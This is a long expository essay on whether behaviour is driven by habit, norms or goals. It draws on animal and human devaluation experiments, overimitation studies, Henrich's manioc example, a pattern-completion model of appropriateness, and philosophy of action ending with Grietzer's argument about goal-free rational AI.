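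Iguchi's rats, which were insensitive after two days, fit the model less well, because the planner should be more certain that early. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) offers a rival account of the same training effect, in which the animal trades the accuracy of planning against the speed of habit. On either account, a habit can be a sensible way to save effort. Daw, Niv and Dayan stress that both their systems serve the same ends, and that the stored values sometimes serve those ends better than planning does.

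### The two-step task

In a rat experiment, the food usually loses its value only once. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task for people in which values keep changing, so each trial works like a small devaluation test.

A participant first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol usually leads to its own coloured screen, but on 30% of trials it leads to the other symbol's screen. The participant then chooses between two more symbols on the screen that appears, and each has some chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly throughout the experiment.

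Suppose the left symbol usually leads to a pink screen and the right symbol to a blue one. A participant chooses left, reaches the blue screen by chance, and wins money there. On the next trial, someone who repeats rewarded choices will choose left again, while someone who uses a model of the task will switch to right, because right is more likely to lead to blue. Both strategies lead to the same choice after a trial with the usual screen, so researchers distinguish them by looking at what people choose after the rare trials with the other screen.

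Seventeen people did 201 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. People were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, but how much more likely depended on whether the usual screen had appeared. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to these choices, and the median weight was 61% on stored values and 39% on the world model.

The brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, another part of the same deep region, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions. Researchers had previously associated this activity with model-free prediction errors. The model-based contribution was larger in people whose choices relied more on planning. Daw and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of learning may be more closely integrated than they had thought.

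The 61% does not measure how habitual people are in general. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan, and used a newer version in which planning earned more reward. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers another explanation for the apparently model-free choices. If people treat "left, then top" as one unit, they may repeat the whole sequence after a win, whichever screen appears between the two choices.

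### Trying to make a habit in the laboratory

A few hundred rewarded presses can give a rat a habit, but habits have been harder to produce in people. By 2018, only one study had done so by training some people for longer than others and then devaluing the outcome. In that study, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for snacks for one day or three, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did.

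De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits in this way.

| What people worked for | How it lost its value | People | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks to the wrists | Experimenters disconnected one wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises in the ears | Experimenters removed one earpiece | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
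| Pictures of coins, worth points | Experimenters announced a market crash | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| M&Ms and Fritos (New York) | People ate their fill of one snack | 64 | 2 sessions in one day | 12 sessions over three days |
| M&Ms and popcorn (Amsterdam) | People ate their fill of one snack | 51 | 16 blocks in one day | 96 blocks over three days |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In the shock experiment, people reduced their responses by an average of 74% for the disconnected wrist and 2% for the other. The noise experiment came closest to a training effect, but the people with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those with a moderate amount. In New York, the long-training group pressed an average of 8,642 times, against 1,897 for the short-training group, and still pressed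 less for the snack they were tired of.

People may still have habits. A student who has just watched an experimenter take off an electrode knows why pressing is pointless and has nothing else to think about. De Wit and colleagues suggest that such obvious devaluation may encourage people to plan. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder do worse on these tests, and researchers had often taken this as a sign of strong habits. De Wit and colleagues argue that if training barely affects the results, the cause may instead be weak goal-directed control.

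Taking away people's time to think has worked better. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues (2019) in which participants practised extensively pressing a particular key for each of several Phoenician letters. The experimenters then changed which keys were correct. People learned the new keys easily and used them when they had time, but pressed the old ones when they had to answer very quickly. The old responses had remained, and a slower process had been overriding them. In a 2020 study by Luque and colleagues, people who had trained extensively under time pressure were slower to respond after the correct outcomes changed, which suggests that the old response was interfering.

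More recently, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reported success with the original devaluation method. People trained by playing a game on their phones during their normal lives, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But the people who engaged most with the game stayed more goal-directed, even though they got more training and more rewards. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was also associated with goal-directed behaviour and not with habits. This fits poorly with the theory that a habit is a stored value. Some models, such as one by Kevin Miller and colleagues (2019), leave out the value and let a habit strengthen every time someone repeats an action, whatever the outcome.

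Plans that name a cue may help people override a habit. In an experiment in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, people made fewer slips with a plan of the form "if I see this picture, I will press that key" than with a plan not to press for a certain outcome, as expected if the picture was triggering the slips. However, De Wit and colleagues found a planning technique ineffective in their coin experiment.

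### How much of daily life is habit

The best-known estimate of how much everyday behaviour is habitual comes from Wood, Quinn and Kashy's *Habits in Everyday Life* (2002). They asked students to record once an hour what they were doing and thinking, and counted a behaviour as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. A little over 40% of the behaviours in their larger study were habits, and students were often thinking about something else while doing them.

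For *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in Britain and Australia what they were doing, six times a day for a week. *Life on autopilot*, an article on the study, gives a total of 3,755 reports. Participants also rated how far they had started the behaviour out of habit, how far they were carrying it out by habit, and whether they had intended it. By these ratings, people started 65% of the behaviours out of habit and carried out 88% by habit.

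It helps to distinguish starting an action from carrying it out, because someone may decide carefully to drive to the hospital and then change gear without thinking. *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* treats the relation between habits and skills as unresolved, and much of the 88% may be skill used to pursue a goal. Exercise was unusual because people often started it out of habit but were less likely to carry it out automatically.

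The behaviours also matched people's intentions 76% of the time. About 46% of behaviours were both intended and started out of habit, while roughly 19% were started out of habit without a matching intention. This last group is closest to the popular idea of a habit, and it is much smaller than the total of about 65% that people started out of habit.

Neither study shows how much behaviour would continue after its outcome lost its value. A person who makes coffee at eight every morning may still stop the day her doctor tells her to. People are also poor judges of why they act. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) compared the reasons people gave for their behaviour with what predicted it, using 809 adults who had a chance to help with a task and 112 students who reported on their coffee drinking. People tended to credit inner states such as mood, but the strength of their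 habits predicted their behaviour as well or better. The 65% could therefore be too low if people overlook habits when they explain themselves, but it could also be too high because people may not notice decisions they make quickly.

### Are habits driven by goals after all?

A professor walks to the door he has used for years, even though he knows builders have closed it. When he reaches it, he realises his mistake and goes round to another entrance. Most habit researchers would say that the familiar path triggered his usual walk to the door, and that he began to act on a goal only when he found the door shut.

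Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) disagree in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*. They argue that habits do respond to changes in what an action achieves and how likely it is to succeed, but slowly, because people pay less attention to the results of a routine. When a habit persists long after its original goal has gone, they say, it has probably become attached to another goal. On their view, the professor may still have had some wish to use his old entrance, and psychologists need not suppose that any behaviour is purposeless.

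The slow adjustment is weak evidence for their view, because the rat with stored values also changed its behaviour after five presses, and it had no represented goal. To prove that a habit depends on a goal, one would have to show that it changes when the outcome's value changes, *before* the person has acted and experienced the new result. Devaluation tests withhold the outcome for this reason, and some researchers have proposed similar tests for language models.

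Wood and colleagues object that the goal view is impossible to refute in practice, because whenever researchers rule out one goal, defenders of the view can suggest another. Jan De Houwer, a psychologist sympathetic to goal explanations, has acknowledged this problem. Wood and colleagues accept that people often form habits while pursuing goals and can override those habits, but hold that the context activates the habitual response directly. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* concludes that changing someone's intentions does little to change their habits.

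In a well-known study of habit, David Neal and colleagues (2011) gave people at a cinema fresh or stale popcorn. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less when it was stale. People with a strong habit ate as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they said they disliked it. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a darkened meeting room on campus, showing music videos, both groups ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh.

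De Houwer suggested that regular cinema-goers might value eating popcorn as part of going. Wood and colleagues reply that these people should then have said they liked the stale popcorn more. That doesn't quite follow, because people can value a ritual and dislike the food. The comparison with the meeting room doesn't settle the matter either, because leaving the cinema removes both the ritual and the cue.

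An experiment with carrots is harder to explain this way. Lin and colleagues (2016) trained hungry people to choose carrots whenever a certain abstract image appeared, and later offered them a choice of carrots or M&Ms. People with extensive training chose carrots more often when the image was on the screen than when it was not. It's hard to think of an eating goal that an arbitrary image would switch on and off, though a critic could propose that people had the goal of giving the answer that went with the image.

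Other findings suggest that habits and goals depend on different conditions. Students who moved to a new university kept exercising regardless of their intentions if they could do it in a similar place, but if the place changed, only those with strong intentions continued. In another study, people tired themselves mentally on some days by using their weaker hand for everyday tasks. On those days they performed more of their habits, including ones that worked against their goals. Habits can also lead to better results by chance. In a study by Schwabe and Wolf (2011), people under stress kept making the same choice during periods when it earned nothing. Unstressed participants tried alternatives, were still doing so when the rewards came back, and earned less overall.

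Wood and colleagues reanalysed De Houwer's data on slips and found separate effects of habits and goals. De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) replied in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* that Wood's group had dismissed goal explanations too easily, and that a finer analysis of the same data favours goals.

Agnes Moors, a co-author of that reply, set out a more ambitious theory with Yannick Boddez and De Houwer in 2017. She argues that people can weigh outcomes quickly and without awareness, and that they choose actions this way by default, with responses driven purely by a stimulus as the exception. Most two-system theories assume instead that weighing outcomes is slow, so habits take over when people are rushed or tired. In Moors's theory, a slip is usually a conflict between two goals, one of which the person may not have noticed.

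If Moors is right, errors made in a hurry are not necessarily evidence of habits. The people in Hardwick's experiment wanted to press the correct key throughout, but they may have pressed the old one because a fast process was still using an outdated belief about which key was correct. But if that belief changes only with more practice, even after the person has learned the correct key, it behaves very much like a stored link between a letter and a key.

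The two sides are partly arguing about different senses of "goal". An observer can attribute some goal to almost any habit, and can often predict the person's behaviour well that way. Wood and colleagues deny a narrower claim, that a represented goal has to be active each time a habit is performed. Their example is a driver who always fastens her seatbelt. The habit serves her safety whether or not she thinks of safety, consciously or unconsciously, when she reaches for the belt. If she also fastens it while waiting for a friend in a parked car, sitting in the driver's seat is probably enough to make her reach for it.

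## Imitation, norms and roles: how society shapes behaviour that nobody chose for its outcome

A driver who fastens her seatbelt out of habit probably knew at some point what seatbelts are for. But people also pick up many behaviours from others without ever learning their purpose, so if such a behaviour has a goal, it may not be theirs. A cook rests her dough overnight because her grandmother did, and a visitor lowers his voice in a church though nobody has asked him to.

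### Copying steps that do nothing

Psychologists distinguish two ways of learning from a demonstration. In *emulation*, the learner notices the demonstrator's result and finds their own way to get it. In *imitation*, the learner copies the actions too. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compares the two using a puzzle box.

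The box had one hole in the top, behind a bolt, and another in the front, behind a door. Only the front hole led to the reward. A stick pushed into the top hole hit a barrier. The demonstrator tapped and removed the bolt, poked a stick into the top hole, then opened the door and pulled out the reward. The box came in an opaque version and a transparent one, which let anyone watching see that the steps at the top hole didn't help to get the reward.

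Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and sixteen children aged three and four at Scottish nurseries tried both boxes, some starting with the opaque one and some with the transparent one. Horner and Whiten counted how often the stick went into the useless top hole, as a share of all the times the participant put it into either hole. These are the medians:

| | Opaque box | Transparent box |
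|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who began with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who began with the transparent box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who began with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who began with the transparent box | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step, poking the top hole, when they couldn't see inside the box and mostly dropped it when they could. Those who had started with the transparent box kept skipping it with the opaque one. The children kept poking the top hole with either box.

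In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying, and they were keen to show her how well they could do it. So in the main experiment she told each child to do whatever they thought necessary to get a sticker, explained that she wouldn't be able to see, and left the room, but the children still copied her.

The groups were small, and chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so they may have learned where to poke without copying the action itself. Both points weaken the evidence that chimpanzees imitate. The children's behaviour is still puzzling, because children of this age don't copy everything. In an earlier study by Stephen Want and Paul Harris, three-year-olds left out a useless action when the demonstrator had said "Oops" after it.

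Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to train children aged three to five not to copy unnecessary actions. They first taught the children to spot such actions in a routine, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children then watched an adult operate unfamiliar objects whose workings they could see. The children still copied the useless steps, even under time pressure and after the adult had told them to copy only what was necessary. Lyons and colleagues called this *over-imitation* and proposed that when a child sees an adult do something on purpose, the child comes to believe that the action is part of how the object works.

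Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a rival explanation, in which the child takes the demonstration to show how people *ought* to do the task. A child who thinks this should also see leaving out a step as a mistake.

On the first explanation, the useless poke is goal-directed behaviour based on the child's false belief that it will help. On the second, the child wants the sticker but pokes the top hole because that's how one does it. The direct warnings count somewhat against the second explanation, since the adult who had set the rule by example was now telling the children to ignore part of it. But different explanations could be true of different children, or of the same child on different days.

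### The manioc case

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks a readiness to copy without understanding has kept people alive. His best-known example is manioc, a starchy root also called cassava. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints at length the chapter in which he discusses it. Bitter varieties grow well in poor soil but release cyanide when people eat them. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, the fibre and the starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

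Suppose one of them tried to find out which steps she could drop. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate vomiting and diarrhoea, so she would conclude that boiling was enough. Her family would feel fine for years before slow effects of cyanide such as goitre and paralysis of the legs appeared. Even then she would have little reason to blame the manioc. Henrich calls such a procedure *causally opaque*, meaning that the people who follow it cannot easily work out what each step does.

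He argues that nobody had to work it out, because safer procedures will spread over the generations if people tend to copy the healthier and more successful members of their community. Similarly, *Cultural evolution* (2021) uses a study of how well Hadza hunters in Tanzania understand their own bows to suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans are acting on faith. Anyone can notice that the laborious early steps remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Only the two-day wait at the end seems to have no visible point, and it takes hardly any effort. They asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich relied on, whether the wait changes the bread. She replied that it makes the bread sourer and improves its texture, and that people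 often comment on how well a woman's bread turns out.

This is a strong objection to manioc as an example of blind copying. A Tukanoan woman may have a represented goal, bread that tastes right. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans could have started waiting through conformity alone and later come to like the result. They suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures to see which they prefer. Either way, the cook's goal differs from the health benefit of waiting.

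The difference matters when circumstances change. A reader's comment on their article quotes the doctor Hans Rosling's account of an outbreak of paralysis in 1981, in a place where people had always processed their cassava for three days. After a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. They knew the rule about processing, but none of them had heard of anyone being poisoned by cassava.

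### Choosing by consequences and choosing by appropriateness

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen described two ways of making a decision. Someone following the *logic of consequences* considers what each option would lead to and picks the one whose results they like best, much as the planning rat does. Someone following the *logic of appropriateness* asks what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in that situation.

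*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha, a traveller stranded in Dallas, spends the night with her old friend Kim. She wants something to read in bed, and passes over a row of volumes labelled "Journal" without a thought. She takes some mediocre short stories instead, though the diaries would interest her far more. In the morning she helps herself to food from Kim's fridge. Guests may eat their host's food but not read her diary, and Martha follows this norm without weighing the pleasure of reading the diaries against the risk of Kim finding out.

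If Martha had been stranded in Tokyo, where another college friend, Kisho, lives, she would have had to think much harder. She wouldn't have known whether an unexpected call would be polite, or whether Kisho would feel obliged to entertain her. She would still have been trying to act appropriately, but to work out how, she would have had to predict his reaction. The two logics are therefore less separate than the contrast suggests.

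The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used a related concept, *habitus*, for the lasting dispositions that people acquire by growing up in a particular social position. These dispositions shape how people speak and carry themselves, what they enjoy, and which schools or jobs they think of as meant for people like them. Bourdieu held that the dispositions usually suit a person's circumstances even though the person did not aim for this. A diplomat's daughter may be at ease at a formal dinner without following any rule she could name. March and Olsen's decision-maker could put the three questions into words, whereas habitus works without the person asking any. It also changes slowly, so someone whose circumstances change quickly may keep behaving in ways that suited the old ones.

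### A model that completes patterns

Neither March and Olsen nor Bourdieu explained how a brain might do this. Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a mechanism. They model a person as an agent with something like a language model in its brain, and their model does not use reward.

The agent receives observations as text and acts by producing text. It has a memory, which stores what has happened to it, and a *global workspace*, which holds whatever bears on the present decision. Each new observation sets off the same sequence:

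1. The observation enters the workspace.
2. The agent retrieves from memory the records that most resemble the present situation.
3. It puts questions to its prediction network, such as "what kind of situation is this?" and "what kind of person am I?", and adds the answers to the workspace.
4. The network predicts what this person would do next, and the agent does it.
5. The agent stores the contents of the workspace in memory.

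One can write the fourth step as

$$a \sim p(\,\cdot \mid o, z_1, \dots, z_K)$$

Here o is the observation, z₁ to z_K are the retrieved memories and the answers, and p is the network, which gives a probability for each possible continuation. The agent draws its action a from those probabilities and never scores actions by how good their results would be.

Suppose Alice's workspace contains "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples", and she sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that Alice eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will most likely eat the banana. The memory "it is forbidden to eat apples" would have the same effect today, but would also affect what she does with other apples.

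When the agent retrieves the same information often enough, the network absorbs it, and the information then shapes behaviour without entering the workspace. This is how the model represents habit. Someone whose friends keep encouraging her to eat vegetables may at first have to remind herself that she is a vegetarian. Later she chooses the vegetables without the reminder, even if she sees a sign that meat is on sale. Leibo and colleagues claim only that text is an adequate way to model what people do, not that people recite these questions to themselves.

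### How precedent and disapproval change the pattern

In this theory, a *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Leibo and colleagues define it by imagining that an agent's memories are edited. Suppose every memory of someone answering a greeting with "hello" is changed so that the person says "duck duck duck" instead. Answering "hello" was a convention for that agent if it now says "duck duck duck", and if editing more memories makes it more likely to do so. A carpenter's way of cutting a joint would not be a convention if she kept to it because it makes the joint stronger.

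Conventions alone can't stop people from doing what they would otherwise prefer. That takes *sanctions*, which are words or actions that express social approval or disapproval. A disapproving sanction works on an agent if

$$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a \mid o, m)$$

where m is the agent's memory and m′ is the same memory with someone's disapproval added after an instance of the action a. Remembering the disapproval makes the action less likely. The person in the memory can be anyone. If Alice hears that a colleague's joke at a funeral appalled everyone, she becomes less likely to joke at funerals herself, though nobody has ever rebuked her for it.

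A *norm* exists when people across a whole society, including strangers, conventionally approve or disapprove of the same behaviour. Convention also determines what counts as disapproval, and members of a culture learn to recognise it. Some norms are explicit, like a speed limit. Others are implicit, like how close to stand to someone while talking, which people can judge but not state precisely. Explicit and implicit norms can conflict. On a road with a limit of 65 miles an hour where everyone drives at 75, a driver may keep to the limit one day and speed up the next because somebody honks.

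### Has the model got rid of goals?

Leibo and colleagues allow that people have goals. They say that when an agent asks what a person like it does, the answer may be something like "make money", which stays in the workspace and affects what the agent does next. That is a represented goal by any ordinary standard. Their model removes the numbers that reward theories use to rank outcomes, which is a smaller change than removing goals.

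They give a good reason for dropping the numbers. A reward theory derives behaviour from what a person likes, but people's tastes often come from what they and those around them already do. Someone who grew up hearing Mongolian folk music may conclude from her memories that she is the kind of person who enjoys it. Preferences can also run in a circle. A man may prefer a beach holiday to climbing when he thinks of his health, climbing to a cultural trip when he thinks of adventure, and the cultural trip to the beach when he thinks of learning. No utility function fits all three choices, because each holiday would need a higher number than the next, all the way round the circle.

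The case for the whole theory is weaker. Leibo and colleagues concede that reward theories can also be stretched to fit all the facts, and rest their case on simplicity. To show that their model can explain whatever a reward theory explains, they imagine putting an instruction to maximise some quantity into the agent's workspace. A powerful enough network will then produce the action most likely to maximise it. But the network must somehow work out which action that is, and if it does so by predicting and comparing outcomes, it contains a planner. The theory looks simple partly because it doesn't describe how the network does this.

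The pattern-completion theory also predicts less than the stored-value rule from the previous section. With a few numbers filled in, that rule predicts on which press a rat will switch from the lever to the chain. The pattern-completion theory can't predict this until someone specifies the network and the memories. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that it also suggests no obvious role for dopamine, a brain chemical whose activity reward theories explain rather well. They leave the question of what signal trains the network to future experiments.

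### Belonging, punishment and unconscious goals

Some people follow norms to achieve a goal, like a driver who slows down only when he sees a police car. A critic might say that everyone who follows a norm is pursuing a goal, such as belonging to a group or avoiding punishment. This is harder to believe of Martha, who could have read the diaries with little risk of Kim finding out. The critic can reply that Martha wants to be a good friend, but this is open to the same objection that researchers raise to goal explanations of habit, that one can always suggest another goal.

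The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues came close to a devaluation test for norms when they asked people about private acts that harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after the dog has died. Many participants said this was wrong and offered reasons, such as the risk of illness. When the interviewer reminded them that the meat was fully cooked, they dropped that reason and looked for another. Eventually they ran out of reasons, laughed or stuttered, and still said it was wrong. If their judgement had depended on a bad outcome, removing the outcome should have changed it. However, the evidence concerns judgements rather than actions, and some people may not have believed that no harm would follow.

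Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied punishment among the Turkana, herders in Kenya who raid other groups for cattle. They described a warrior who had contributed nothing to a raid, and asked people whether they would criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or refuse to let their daughter marry him. People endorsed these sanctions more often when the warrior was a coward than when he was unskilled. Leibo and colleagues take this to show that people punish others for breaking the norm, not for performing poorly. But punishing cowards more would also make sense to someone thinking only of consequences, since the threat of punishment may stop a man from running away but won't make him more skilled.

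The social psychologist John Bargh argued that a situation can activate a goal, and that the person can then pursue it, without the person being aware of either. If so, people who say they are just doing what one does may still have a represented goal. Much of the evidence came from *priming* experiments, in which participants see certain words in an apparently unrelated task and researchers then test whether this affects their behaviour.

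Two of the best-known results failed to replicate. In 1996 Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated this in 2012 with more participants and automatic timing, and found no effect. In their second experiment, the effect appeared only when the experimenters expected people to walk slowly. The other result is more directly about goals. In 2001 Bargh and colleagues reported that people did better on a demanding task after seeing words such as "strive" and "attain". In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues reported two failed attempts to reproduce this, the first with 98 people and the second with 66.

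Priming research as a whole has held up somewhat better than these two studies. In 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies of word priming and found a small average effect on behaviour, which was larger when the words related to something the participants valued. With an average effect this small, it would be rash to explain someone's behaviour by a goal that a stray word supposedly triggered. But even if words are a poor way of triggering goals, people can pursue goals unconsciously, as when someone reaches for a glass of water in mid-conversation.

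People's own explanations don't help much in deciding whether they chose a behaviour for its outcome. Researchers asked Jains in India why they place a flower on an idol during worship. Some said it was to become purified like a flower, some that the scent made worship more pleasant, and some that it meant nothing and was simply what Jain worshippers do. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a worshipper needs no reason until somebody asks for one, and that coming up with a reason is a separate task.

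### Does the culture have the purpose?

Henrich writes that cultural evolution "is often much smarter than we are", and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, summarises his view as the culture being smarter than the people in it. This could be taken to mean that the culture has the goal its members lack. The Tukanoans' procedure has an attributed goal, in the sense that saying it is *for* removing cyanide usefully explains why it has the steps it has.

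But nothing in the process Henrich describes represents an outcome. People copy neighbours who seem to be doing well, and over time the procedures that keep people healthy become more common. If a plant breeder gave the Tukanoans a variety of manioc without cyanide, the procedure would immediately lose its medical value, but people would carry on with it. They might abandon it over the following decades if families who skipped steps stayed healthy and others began to copy them. Like the rat with stored values, the process responds to results only after they have happened.

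Norms and imitation also preserve practices that do no good. Leibo and colleagues mention a bloody religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. People's approval of one way and disapproval of the other is enough to keep the practice going. Copying successful people tends to preserve whatever helps people survive or gets others to copy them. According to the Notre Dame page, what is preserved need not be true, moral or even efficient.

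Henrich describes a practice that may have worked only because people were wrong about it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that this sent them in more or less random directions, which would have helped because caribou learn to avoid places where hunters keep returning. Hunters who realised that the bone couldn't predict anything would probably have gone back to their favourite spots. If he is right, each hunter had a clear goal, to find caribou, but a mistaken idea of how the bone helped. Henrich says only that the ritual may have worked this way.

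Spices are a more ordinary case. Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman studied 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world and found that cooks in hot countries, where meat spoils faster, use more spices and more of the ones that kill bacteria. They think these recipes spread because people imitated healthier families. Babies dislike chilli, but children in the Mexican highlands gradually come to enjoy it, without anyone forcing them, because they want to be like the people they admire. By the time they cook for themselves, they add chilli because the stew tastes better with it.

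## The philosophical case that rational action needs no goal

Many philosophers explain people's reasons for acting as Donald Davidson did in 1963. On his view, someone flips a light switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*). Davidson called this desire and belief together a *primary reason*, and he argued that they also cause the action.

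Davidson's account lets someone act for a reason without seeking a result. According to *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of university notes, he required only a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. Ferrero, in a chapter for *A Companion to Davidson*, notes that these attitudes range from urges to a sense of duty. A man who repays a loan because he owes the money therefore has a primary reason, even if he expects nothing good to come of it.

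In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why?" and expect a reason. She imagined a man moving a pump handle up and down. He moves the handle to pump water, pumps the water to fill the tank of a house, and fills the tank because someone has poisoned the water and he wants to kill the people who live there. If he hasn't noticed that the pump is clicking, it makes no sense to ask why he is making it click. But Anscombe accepted "for no particular reason" as a proper answer, just as "none" is a proper answer to someone who asks how much money you have in your pocket.

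Hunter's *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* argues that Davidson and Anscombe held very similar views of what a person must know about her own action. In one of Davidson's cases, someone who turns on the light also alerts a prowler, but not intentionally, because she doesn't know he is there. Neither philosopher thought that every intentional action is done to achieve some further outcome.

### Anger and skill

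Rosalind Hursthouse went further in 1991, arguing that people do some things intentionally but not for a reason, and that the emotion behind these actions explains them better than any belief paired with a desire. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, by Scarantino and Nielsen, describes her cases, which include kicking a table in anger and gouging the eyes out of someone's picture from hatred.

A defender of Davidson can say that the woman with the picture wants to gouge it and believes that she is gouging it. This supplies the pair of desire and belief, but no aim beyond the act, since she knows that the person in the picture won't feel anything. Similarly, a man who kicks a table in anger stops when the anger fades, whatever has happened to the table, whereas a man who pushes it out of his way stops once the way is clear. Scarantino and Nielsen reject the defence and hold that emotional actions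 need no such pair. But nobody thinks of kicking a table as competent, so Hursthouse's cases leave open whether people can act *skilfully* with no aim in mind.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of early AI, thought people could act rationally without a goal. He argued that a beginner at driving or chess follows rules and chooses goals, but an expert mostly sees what the situation calls for and does it. He borrowed Maurice Merleau-Ponty's example of a gallery visitor who steps back from a large painting until she can see it properly. She feels that she is too close, and the feeling eases as she moves, but she has no particular distance in mind. On Dreyfus's account, she is more like a swimming bacterium, which responds to whether conditions are improving, than a thermostat, which is set to a target temperature.

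Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess, add numbers that he heard about once a second while he played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. The adding left him little room for conscious deliberation, but behaviour can be goal-directed without it, so he may still have had a goal. An outcome devaluation test would have been more revealing, such as telling him just before a game that the loser would take the prize and watching whether he kept making strong moves. Dreyfus accepted that experts go back to deliberating when a situation is unfamiliar.

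### Goods internal to a practice

While Dreyfus was concerned with how people act from moment to moment, Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), was more interested in what makes a whole activity worth taking part in. He imagined teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn, and offering the child sweets for each game and more for a win. As long as the child plays only for the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. But he may come to value the analysis and imagination that chess demands, and then he would defeat only himself by cheating.

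MacIntyre called the sweets a good *external* to chess, because there are other ways to get them. The goods *internal* to chess are available only to people who play chess or something very like it. He used the word *practice* for a complex, cooperative activity that has internal goods and its own standards of excellence. Farming and physics count, but throwing a ball skilfully does not.

In his February 2026 essay *After Orthogonality*, published in the online magazine The Gradient, Peli Grietzer makes the more radical argument that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Grietzer would rather AIs reason the way a good mathematician or a good friend does.

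Grietzer defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources, in which actions that score well by the standards tend to lead to more such actions. Mathematics is an example. A good proof gives other people a technique they can use and a better sense of what a good proof is. His slogan is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing mathematics well, and someone who cares about honesty promotes it honestly. He calls this way of deliberating *eudaimonic rationality*, after the Greek word for flourishing.

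Grietzer credits MacIntyre with inspiring his use of "practice". A scientist who spreads a theory by faking data is like the child in MacIntyre's example who cheats at chess for sweets. But MacIntyre's definition of a practice mentions ends, and he thought that people who pursue excellence in a practice come to a richer idea of the ends it involves.

### What makes mathematics good

Grietzer's main example comes from *What is good mathematics?*, a 2007 article by the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao lists many qualities that can make mathematics good, such as elegance, rigour and usefulness. He then observes that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with others, as part of a larger story.

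One of Tao's stories begins with a theorem that Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975. Roughly, if a set contains a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, it also contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Hillel Furstenberg and Timothy Gowers later found very different proofs, and each led to new research. In 2004 Ben Green and Tao drew on these ideas to show that the prime numbers, which are too sparse for Szemerédi's theorem to cover, contain such sequences too. A short example is 5, 11, 17, 23, 29.

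One could read Tao as describing either a way of working that mathematicians should follow or a kind of event that they should make as common as possible. Grietzer thinks the account fits both readings because, in ordinary circumstances, the most excellent mathematics a person can do is also roughly the mathematics that does most for future excellence. He calls this match the *material efficacy condition* and thinks an activity can have its own standards of excellence only if it meets this condition.

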